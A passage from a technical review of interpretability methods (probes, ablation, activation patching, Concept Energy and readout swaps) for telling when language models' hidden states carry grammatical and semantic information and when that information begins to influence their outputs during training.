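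*Φ(d cos θ / 2σ)*,

even with the best threshold. When a new probe is 95% accurate, the old one is about 79% accurate after a turn of 60°, 61% after 80°, and 50% after 90°. The information is as easy to extract as before, but the old probe is looking in the wrong direction.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found turns of this size when they compared the subspaces their probes used. Angles of around 60° were normal within a single training run. Between runs from different starting weights, the angles were above 80°, so a probe trained on one run would be nearly useless on another. A drop in a frozen probe's performance is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost information, though steady performance is stronger evidence that the format is stable.

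Refitting has the opposite weakness, because a new probe can compensate for changes that would affect the network's own computation. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, refitted classifiers after each of 50 passes through a language model's training data. The classifiers' results stayed fairly stable while the model's predictions improved, and they concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how models learn. That conclusion is probably too strong, because each pass covered more than 227 million tokens and the decodable information could have appeared before the first measurement. Studies with earlier checkpoints have since found steep rises in decodable information.

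A probe trained on the finished model can also be applied to earlier checkpoints. This shows when the final format appeared. The probe can miss information that was present earlier in another format, so it cannot show when the information first became available.

### The order in which contents become decodable

Liu and colleagues made an early systematic attempt to date different kinds of knowledge in this way. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. For linguistic properties such as part of speech, 97% of the improvement in probe scores came within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It hardly learned most of the reasoning tasks, and on one of them, which involved choosing words like "never" and "always", it scored best at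 initialisation.

Some of the tests used a trained classifier, while others checked whether the model itself preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The model's preferences developed about as fast as the classifiers' scores, and sometimes faster. These results give no sign that the model encoded information before using it, but the two sets of tests covered different properties, and a brief gap could have fallen between checkpoints.

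A study from January 2026 applied one kind of probe to three levels of language. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for subspaces in which distances between hidden states match distances that linguists would assign. For items *i* and *j* with linguistic distance *d*<sub>ij</sub>, the probe is a matrix *B* that minimises

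*Σ*<sub>i,j</sub> *| ‖(h*<sub>i</sub> *− h*<sub>j</sub>*)B‖*<sup>2</sup> *− d*<sub>ij</sub> *|*.

For phonemes, they used English vowels and counted the articulatory features, such as tongue position, on which two vowels differ. For word meanings, they counted steps between nouns in WordNet, a database that links "cat" to more general terms such as "animal". For syntax, they counted links in the tree of dependencies between words. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "cabinet" is one link from "keys" and "to" is two links away, although "to" is closer in the sentence. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances on test items, where 1 means that the two sets of distances are in exactly the same order.

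The researchers tested Pythia and Llama 2 models on text, and Wav2Vec 2.0 models, which learn from audio by filling in hidden segments, on synthetic speech. They also tested untrained models and models trained on French, music or environmental sounds. These controls changed how the scores should be read:

- **Phonemes:** The trained English speech model scored 0.75 and an untrained one 0.2. Models trained on music or environmental sounds did poorly, so general practice with audio does not explain the result.
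- **Word meanings:** Pythia-1.4B reached 0.29 and Llama 2 about 0.41. The 94-million-parameter speech model reached only about 0.10, while models of the same size trained on music and environmental sounds reached about 0.07. Much of its score probably came from sound, since related terms such as "dog" and "hunting dog" also sound alike.
- **Syntax:** The speech model scored 0.76 and Pythia-1.4B scored 0.81. The control models also scored fairly well, because words that are close in a sentence tend to be close in its tree. Only the models trained on English matched the real trees better than a simple chain linking each word to its neighbour.

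Orhan and colleagues then repeated the probing at checkpoints of the 94-million-parameter speech model. Phonemes came first, then word meanings, then syntax, and each stage required roughly ten times more training data than the one before. Phonemic structure emerged after about a billion words, counting repetitions, whereas a child hears about ten million in the first year.

The evidence that phonemes come before syntax is stronger than the evidence that word meanings come between them. To compare the timing, the researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. A score that stops rising at 0.10 then looks as complete as one that reaches 0.75, and an early plateau looks like early learning. The researchers accept that the order of word meanings and syntax is unresolved. They could not test whether text models follow the whole sequence, because the text models with available checkpoints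 take words and word pieces as input rather than letters or sounds. They also used only probes, so the models may have started using these structures in a different order.

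## Checking that the state does not yet influence behaviour

A probe can show that a hidden state carries information, but not that the information is unused. Calling it unused means claiming that the network would have behaved the same way if the state had carried different information. To test this causal claim, a researcher has to change the state and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

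### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property *Z* of its inputs. The activations must carry information about *Z*, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent *Z*. An unused state meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion.

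A successful probe establishes the first criterion, and Harding defines interventions to test the other two. Let *h(s)* be the hidden state for an input *s*, and let *a* be an intervention that replaces it with *a(h(s))*. Ideally, the intervention would target *Z* exactly as the later layers decode it, but we cannot directly observe how they do this. Harding therefore uses instead all the successful probes that plausibly resemble what the later layers could do.

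An *ablate* intervention makes each of these probes less certain about *Z*:

*H(g*<sub>Z</sub>*(a(h(s)))) > H(g*<sub>Z</sub>*(h(s)))*,

where *g*<sub>Z</sub>*(h(s))* is the probe's distribution over the possible values of *Z*, and *H* is its entropy. The intervention must also leave the probes' predictions about every other property *Y* almost unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition:

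*D*<sub>KL</sub>*(g*<sub>Y</sub>*(h(s)) ‖ g*<sub>Y</sub>*(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0*.

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are. The network uses information about a property if ablating that information makes its output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If ablating the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses it. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be such evidence, because it concerns tense.

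A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards some chosen distribution *q*<sub>Z</sub>:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>*(q*<sub>Z</sub> *‖ g*<sub>Z</sub>*(a(h(s)))) < D*<sub>KL</sub>*(q*<sub>Z</sub> *‖ g*<sub>Z</sub>*(h(s)))*.

A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention towards the true value of *Z*, and it must also meet the control condition. If it improves the output in the expected way, the original state misrepresented *Z*.

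For example, suppose a very small network has a hidden state with two entries. Entry *h*<sub>1</sub> is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the noun nearest the verb. "The keys to the cabinet" gives (1, −1). As before, the model chooses "are" when *m* is above zero. At an early checkpoint *m* = 2*h*<sub>2</sub>, so the choice depends only on the nearest noun. At a later checkpoint *m* = 4*h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>2</sub>.

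| Intervention on "The keys to the cabinet" | Hidden state | *m*, early checkpoint | *m*, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | −2 ("is") | 2 ("are") |
| Ablate the subject's number | (0, −1) | −2 ("is") | −2 ("is") |
| Modify it to singular | (−1, −1) | −2 ("is") | −6 ("is") |

If a probe assigned a 95% probability to the subject being plural, ablation raises the probe's entropy from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit, which means it now rates singular and plural as equally likely. The later checkpoint then produces the wrong verb form, so it was using the subject's number. The same ablation does not change the early checkpoint's output.

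The control condition guards against a false positive. If the researcher had set both entries to zero, *m* at the early checkpoint would have moved from −2 to 0, and the subject's number would have seemed to influence behaviour. The researcher could detect this mistake with a probe for the nearest noun, because the probe's prediction would shift by about 0.71 bits when it should hardly shift.

Suppose the network wrongly produces (−1, −1) for the same phrase. Correcting the state at the later checkpoint moves *m* from −6 to 2 and fixes the verb, so the state misrepresented the subject. At the early checkpoint, the correction has no effect. On Harding's test, an unused state therefore cannot misrepresent anything, which agrees with Dretske's view. A teleosemanticist who bases content on the function of the mechanism that produced the state would disagree. Harding offers the criteria as building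 blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim to settle such disputes.

The use test is hard to apply early in training because it measures a drop in performance, and a model that chooses verbs at chance has no above-chance accuracy to lose. Harding notes that it is unclear how much degradation to expect on inputs that a system already gets wrong. For an early checkpoint, it is better to test whether the intervention changes *m* at all.

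### Removing information and exchanging activations

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of that name, is a practical approximation to the ablate intervention. The researcher fits a linear probe with weights *w* and removes its direction from every hidden state:

*h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖*<sup>2</sup>*) w*.

The researcher then fits a new probe to what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes no longer succeed, then runs the rest of the network on the reduced states. Removing many directions may do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

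Harding identifies two weaknesses. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property, so later layers might too. The method can also remove other properties whose directions overlap with the one being studied. Suppose that in the small network the probe for the subject's number had learned the direction (0.8, 0.6) because subjects and nearby nouns usually agree. Removing that direction changes the state for "The keys to the cabinets" from (1, 1) to (−0.12, 0.16). At the early checkpoint, *m* then falls from 2 to 0.32, so the subject's number would look important even though that checkpoint doesn't use it.

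Another method, called activation patching or an interchange intervention, takes activations from a model's run on one input and inserts them into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations of one component, and inserts them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

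For verb agreement, the researcher would insert the network's state for "The key to the cabinet" into its run on "The keys to the cabinet". This counts as a modify intervention if the inputs differ only in the subject's number. Harding adds that the inserted state must be correct, and the input alone does not guarantee that.

Exchanging the whole last hidden state makes the model give the output for the other phrase, since the output depends on nothing else. This doesn't show where the information is, but it is still informative at an early checkpoint. If *m* hardly changes across many such pairs, the subject's number has little net effect on the choice of verb by any route.

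### Why a null result is weak evidence

An intervention can leave behaviour unchanged even though the network uses the information, for example because another pathway compensates. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which later components that are normally inactive took over when researchers removed an earlier one. This cannot happen at the last hidden state, because only the readout follows it, but it is a concern in middle layers. Harding suggests applying the model's own readout after each later layer, which might reveal an effect before other components cancel it.

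The researcher may also have changed the wrong direction. This seems to have happened in a study of emotions in CrystalCoder, a language model with published checkpoints. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for anger at each checkpoint and added it to the hidden states. This did not make the model's responses noticeably angrier until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger at earlier checkpoints. Before 48% of training, the extracted direction was little better than noise. A researcher who relied on this intervention alone would have dated the model's use of anger too late. The study also used the same steering strength throughout, so the size of the change relative to the hidden states may have varied as the hidden states grew or shrank.

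The choice of test inputs also matters. In "The keys to the cabinets", both nouns are plural. Ablating the subject's number at the later checkpoint lowers *m* from 6 to 2, but the model still chooses "are". Someone who tested only phrases like this, and recorded only which verb the model chose, would wrongly conclude that the model was not using the subject's number.

A null result is more convincing if the same procedure has a clear effect at a later checkpoint, where the model chooses verbs correctly. The researcher should refit the direction there, because the direction that encodes a property can change during training. Reporting how large an effect the experiment could have missed also helps. With 320 independent pairs and changes in *m* that have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval around an average of zero extends about 0.11 either way. The researcher can then conclude that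 any average effect is probably smaller than that, but not that there is none.

### Interventions that create an influence

The opposite error is to conclude that a state is used because an intervention on it changes the output. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

*y = 0·h*<sub>1</sub> *+ 2·h*<sub>2</sub> *+ 1·h*<sub>3</sub>.

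Unit *h*<sub>1</sub> carries the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit *h*<sub>2</sub> could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only *h*<sub>3</sub> passes the input on to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The patch moves the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in *h*<sub>1</sub> to switch on *h*<sub>2</sub>, which no input does. The result can therefore wrongly suggest that this direction carries the input to the output.

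They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. In the hidden units of one feed-forward layer, the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all the layer's hidden units slightly strengthened the preference. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

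By contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model then rated the wrong name as more likely. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads could not read, and 123.6% when the whole state was patched.

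This problem is especially serious for unused states, because the illusion requires a state that carries information without affecting the output. At the early checkpoint of the small network, patching along (1, 1)/√2 from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" gives the state (0, −2). This moves *m* from −2 to −4, towards the singular verb, as if the checkpoint used the subject's number. But no phrase produces the state (0, −2), and patching in the whole state from "The key to the cabinet" leaves *m* at −2.

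Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. They apply Makelov and colleagues' check to *h*<sub>3</sub>, which everyone accepts as the real path in the copying network. When they remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the real path would fail the check too.

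The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, which gives an output of 5 for both *h*<sub>3</sub> and the supposedly illusory direction. With either length, the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer lets the illusory direction take over the role of *h*<sub>3</sub>. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

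Wu and colleagues regard the GPT-2 result as a discovery about distributed representations if it holds up, and as a failed search if it does not. But the claim that a state does not yet influence behaviour is about the network's normal operation, so an effect that appears only in states the network never reaches doesn't refute it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one divides a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes *m* by −2, patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +2, and the total is zero.

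Training a direction to have as large an effect as possible tends to select these inflated parts. On a movie-review task, trained directions in the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Within networks, such directions had effects even where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces.

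Patching the whole state is a good check on a trained direction, but a result of zero can also mean that two real influences cancel. With a linear readout, a researcher can always describe an unused direction as two directions with opposite effects, so claiming that they are separate influences requires a further reason, such as evidence that different components produce them.

### When the mapping is too flexible

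Researchers sometimes test a whole algorithm instead of a single property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a network *L* implements an algorithm *H* when interventions on the two have matching results:

*τ(Run(L*<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(H*<sub>ω(i)</sub>*)*.

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, *ω(i)* is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The difficulty is deciding which translations to allow.

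In one of their examples, an algorithm receives four binary inputs. *B*<sub>1</sub> records whether the first two match, *B*<sub>2</sub> records whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are equal. Another system computes the same output differently. *D*<sub>1</sub> records whether the first two inputs match, but *D*<sub>2</sub> computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*<sub>2</sub>. Changing *D*<sub>1</sub> alone never affects the output, so *D*<sub>1</sub> is an unused state.

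A one-to-one recoding nonetheless turns this system into the original algorithm. Let *B*<sub>1</sub> be *D*<sub>1</sub>, and let *B*<sub>2</sub> be 1 when *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are equal. Changing *B*<sub>1</sub> while holding *B*<sub>2</sub> fixed now affects the output, because it requires changing both *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, and the output copies *D*<sub>2</sub>. Whether the state counts as used therefore depends on which other variables we hold fixed when we change it.

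Geiger and colleagues warn that looser mappings may allow too many claims about representation. A probe powerful enough to do the processing itself raises a similar problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear mapping sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping has learned the task. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the kind of mapping in advance, testing it on new inputs, and running the same search on the network before training. If the search succeeds there too, its success at a later checkpoint is weak evidence of what training has produced.

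### Influence without decodability

The subject's number can be decoded from early Pythia even though it doesn't affect the model's choice of verb. States can also influence behaviour where probes fail. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors in six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf makes each vector by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts without examples from the average for prompts with examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector to the hidden state for a new prompt often makes the model perform the task.

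Nadaf compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, the vector worked, but the logit lens put the correct answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens no more than 10% of the time at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector produced the right answer 88% of the time, while the logit lens succeeded for only 5.6% of prompts at its best layer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases. A separate check in the same paper found 14 such cases instead of 10, so the exact number is uncertain.

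These results show that failing to decode the answer at a given layer is poor evidence that changes to that layer have no effect on the answer. However, they do not show that the model was using an answer that nobody could decode. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions that later layers carry out. A vector that leads the model to name a capital does not have to contain the word "Paris".

In three of the 72 combinations, the logit lens succeeded and the function vector failed. This is weaker evidence that a state can carry information without influencing behaviour, because Nadaf's procedure may have produced a bad vector for those tasks.

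### Concept Energy

Another measure asks whether the training loss is sensitive to the directions that encode a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, call it Concept Energy. They begin with the gradient *g = ∂L/∂h*, which describes how a small change in the hidden state would change the next-token loss. They then fit a linear probe for the concept and calculate what share of the squared gradient lies along the probe's directions *U*:

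*π = Σ‖U*<sup>T</sup>*g‖*<sup>2</sup> */ Σ‖g‖*<sup>2</sup>.

A random set of *k* directions in a *d*-dimensional state would capture *k/d* on average, so they define

*OE = log*<sub>2</sub>*(π / (k/d))*.

Concept Energy is the difference between this quantity for the real probe and for a probe trained on random labels:

*CE = OE*<sub>real</sub> *− OE*<sub>control</sub>.

For example, a single random direction in 1,024 dimensions should capture 1/1,024 of the squared gradient. If the direction for grammatical number captures eight times that share and the control direction captures twice that share, the Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

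Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger. If the highest peak is used instead of the first, the counts fall to eight and seven.

For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, decodability rose fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357. The measurements were too infrequent to separate these two events. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was already 84.7% accurate, so some of the early decodability may reflect that word rather than the subject.

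Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. In the copying network, for example, the output is more sensitive to the dormant unit *h*<sub>2</sub> than to any other unit, but *h*<sub>2</sub> never varies, so it carries no information. A concept in full use could also have low energy. If the model already predicts verbs almost perfectly, the gradient on those predictions is close to zero. The measure is most useful for showing whether training pushes a state along a certain direction, which bears on how the state may come into use.

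### Behaviour that changes before the score does

Whether a state seems to influence behaviour also depends on how researchers score the behaviour. Many abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this suddenness often came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that other measures of the same outputs improved gradually.

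Consider a task whose answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
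| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount in each row, but most of the improvement in whole answers comes at the end. The slope of *p*<sup>10</sup> is 10*p*<sup>9</sup>, so a small increase in *p* raises the whole-answer score about 200 times as much at 0.9 as at 0.5. On a test with 100 questions, a model at 0.5 and a model at 0.6 would each most likely get none right. A researcher could easily conclude that whatever changed inside the network between those points had no effect on behaviour.

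Scoring the choice between two verbs can hide gradual change in the same way. Suppose again that the readout favours "is" by three units, and that the subject's number shifts *m* by *c* units towards the correct verb. Accuracy stays at 50% until *c* passes 3 and then jumps to 100%, although the difference in *m* between plural and singular subjects, 2*c*, grows steadily from the start.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure influence in GPT-2. The disputed direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average but reversed its choice in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude from the 4.2% that no relevant structure was found. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure, the 46.7%, because several components often contribute to one decision, and three components with effects of this size would together reverse it. The graded measure is better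 for checking whether a state has begun to influence behaviour, because it can detect influences too small to change any decision.

A graded score can still show a sudden change, because accuracy per token could itself jump. The all-or-nothing score is also valid, since a user who needs a ten-digit number gets little from nine correct digits. It measures when the model became able to do the task, which can be much later than when the state began to affect its outputs.

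## A worked case: subject number early in a language model's training

Pythia-6.9B chose between "is" and "are" with 50% accuracy at step 512 and 100% accuracy at step 2,000. Its hidden states might have improved between those steps, or its readout might have learned to use information they already carried. Studies of how language models develop usually date a capability by the model's outputs, which all pass through a readout that is still being trained. He et al. tried to separate the two explanations.

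### How a score changes between checkpoints

A token's score, or logit, is *ℓ = h · w*, where *h* is the last hidden state and *w* is the token's row in the readout. Training changes both, so at a later checkpoint the score is

*(h + Δh) · (w + Δw) = h · w + Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw*.

Subtracting the old score leaves

*Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw*.

The term *Δh · w* is the effect of changing only the hidden state, and *h · Δw* is the effect of changing only the readout. The last term appears only when both change. The same expansion applies to the choice between *is* and *are*, with the difference *d = w*<sub>are</sub> *− w*<sub>is</sub> in place of *w*.

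A toy model with two dimensions shows how information can be present but unexpressed. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (−1, 1) after a singular one. Only the first entry depends on number. At an early checkpoint *d* = (0, −1), so *m = h · d* is −1 for both kinds of subject and the model always chooses "is". A probe could still separate the two perfectly along the first axis. At a later checkpoint, the hidden states are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and *d* = (2, −1):

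| Subject | Early *m* | *Δh · d* | *h · Δd* | *Δh · Δd* | Later *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | −1 ("is") | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 ("are") |
| Singular | −1 ("is") | 0 | −2 | −2 | −5 ("is") |

The change in the hidden states has no effect on its own, because the early readout gives no weight to the axis along which they moved. The change in the readout accounts for half of the total change on its own. The other half requires both changes, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

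### Availability, expression and the readout swap

He and colleagues measure availability and expression at each checkpoint. Availability is how accurately a probe recovers the task information from the hidden state. Expression is how often the model's own readout scores the correct answer above one chosen alternative. Their prompts are balanced, so chance is 50%.

They also use a readout swap, which takes hidden states from checkpoint *t* and scores them with the readout from checkpoint *s*:

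*m*<sup>(t,s)</sup> *= h*<sup>(t)</sup> *· (w*<sup>(s)</sup><sub>correct</sub> *− w*<sup>(s)</sup><sub>alternative</sub>*)*.

Expression is the case where *s = t*. When *s* differs from *t*, the swap isolates the term *h · Δw*. In the toy model, the later readout scores the early hidden states 1 and −3, both correct, while the early readout still scores the later hidden states −1 and −1.

If a readout from later in training could already decode the step-512 states, swapping it in should show this. He and colleagues therefore tried the readout from every intermediate checkpoint in their sample and kept the best result. The table shows their results for several kinds of prompt. For the column on other readouts, they chose the best readout on half of the prompts and scored it on the other half.

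| Model and prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, second noun singular or plural | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 1B, second noun singular or plural | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
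| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

The probe's success on agreement is unlikely to be an artefact. Its accuracy was near chance before the model was trained, and for "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-6.9B, probes given only the words of the prompt or random numbers also stayed near chance. A gap between the probe and the model is not inevitable, since the two improved together for "himself" and "herself" (last row).

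The gap may have been short. On the two simpler kinds of agreement prompt, the model's own accuracy had already risen by step 1,000. Pythia's developers published no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so nobody can tell from the public checkpoints when the gap closed.

### What an accuracy of 50% leaves open

He and colleagues explain the gap as a mismatch of directions, as in the toy model. But a fixed preference for "is" would also give 50%, even if the subject's number was affecting the scores.

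A fixed preference of this kind can hide information that has already reached the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small, fully trained language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. They then compared different quantities by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A probe reached 0.96, and the model's own difference in score between "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Nearly all the information had therefore reached the output, but every difference was on the "yes" side of zero. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

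If the same test were run on Pythia at step 512, an AUC for *m* near 0.5 would mean that the readout was pointing the wrong way, while a high AUC would mean that a fixed preference was masking a real influence. He and colleagues report only how often *m* favours the correct verb, and that figure cannot distinguish the two cases. A fixed preference for "is" would be unsurprising so early in training, when the model has mainly learned how common each token is.

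The 22% for "The author that admires the senators" does not fit a fixed preference, which would have produced about 50% there too. Something related to the subject's number was making the wrong choice more likely. It may have been the second noun, if it usually differed in number from the subject.

### The final readout and the problem of rotation

By step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout chose the correct verb for 80.0% of the simple prompts. When He and colleagues decoded the same hidden states with the readout from the end of training, accuracy rose to 92.5%. This looks like evidence that the hidden states already contained information that the final readout could use but the early one could not.

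Swaps between checkpoints are hard to interpret because the axes of a hidden state have no fixed meaning from one to the next. If training applied the same rotation to every hidden state and readout row, their dot products would stay the same, and so would the model's behaviour. A swap would still give different results, because it would combine hidden states from before the rotation with readout rows from after it.

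To check for this, He and colleagues used an orthogonal Procrustes alignment. This finds the rotation (or reflection) *R* that minimises

*‖W*<sub>final</sub>*R − W*<sub>1000</sub>*‖*<sup>2</sup>,

where each *W* is a whole readout matrix. They applied *R* to the final readout and repeated the swap. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, far below the 80.0% of the model's own readout. Matching only the scale or the lengths of the rows had almost no effect.

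A rotation keeps the length of each row and the angles between rows. The final readout's advantage therefore depends on how its rows are oriented relative to the step-1,000 hidden states. It can't come from a better arrangement of the words among themselves, such as a larger distance between "is" and "are".

That orientation could still reflect real development. Training may have turned the difference between "are" and "is" towards a direction that already separated singular from plural subjects. The alignment fits about 50,000 rows at once, so it could easily turn this one difference away from that direction. Alternatively, the coordinates may have drifted between the checkpoints, which would make the original swap an unfair comparison. The two accuracies don't show which happened, so the rise to 92.5% is weak evidence that the early model already held the answer in the form the finished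 model uses. The probe results are unaffected, because a new probe is fitted at each checkpoint.

The evidence of a lag is stronger for next-token prediction in general. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-512 states gave a loss 0.15 nats lower than the step-512 readout did (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). On a smaller sample of the text, the step-1,000 readout was still the best after alignment. But only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, where the improvement was 0.06 nats.

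### Tracking the readout itself

To find out when the readout changed, He and colleagues developed parameter-trajectory crosscoding. It differs from the crosscoders that Ge and colleagues used in fitting its dictionary to the rows of the readout instead of to hidden states, so it needs only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. At each checkpoint *t*, subtract the average row from every row and rescale the result. This gives a vector *x*<sub>v</sub><sup>(t)</sup> for each token *v*.
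2. Combine a token's rows from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, *z*<sub>v</sub> *= Σ*<sub>t</sub> *(x*<sub>v</sub><sup>(t)</sup>*E*<sup>(t)</sup> *+ b*<sup>(t)</sup>*)*.
3. At each checkpoint, keep feature *f* only if its contribution is large enough, that is, if *z*<sub>v,f</sub> *‖D*<sub>f</sub><sup>(t)</sup>*‖ > θ*<sub>f</sub>. Here *D*<sub>f</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the feature's direction at that checkpoint, and *θ*<sub>f</sub> is a learned threshold.
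4. Rebuild the row by adding up the contributions *z*<sub>v,f</sub> *D*<sub>f</sub><sup>(t)</sup> of the features that remain, plus a constant vector.

Training adjusts the encoders *E*, the directions *D* and the thresholds to make the rebuilt rows accurate while using few features. The length of a feature's direction shows how far the feature moves its tokens' scores for a given hidden state. The dictionary for Pythia-1B has 24,576 features. It uses about 2% of them for a typical row and explains 86% of the variation in the rows.

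He and colleagues then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the features' lengths and directions. They combined the six into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. In all three Pythia models they studied, the score stood out most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia models gave the same window.

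The window is least certain for Pythia-6.9B. When He and colleagues resampled its features 400 times, only 222 of the samples gave that window. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another developer, the score peaked at 1% to 3% of training, but the peak was not clearly above chance.

A test that did not use the dictionary also found early change. It used probes on the readout rows of Pythia-160M to identify words from 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. The probes' median accuracy rose from 50% before the model was trained to 87% at the end of its training, and every category was decodable by step 1,000.

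So the model's verb choices improved at about the same time as its readout was reorganising. The timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other, because the hidden states were also changing and the initial increase in the learning rate ended at step 1,430.

### Eight features that carry the verb choice

The dictionary also makes it possible to find which parts of the readout matter for agreement. He and colleagues used the same combination as for prompts like "84 is greater than": Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states and the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout. On half of the prompts, they identified the eight features that contributed most to the correct verb. They then tested the effect of removing these features on the other half:

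| Features in the reconstructed final readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 90.0% |
| All but the eight | 48.7% |
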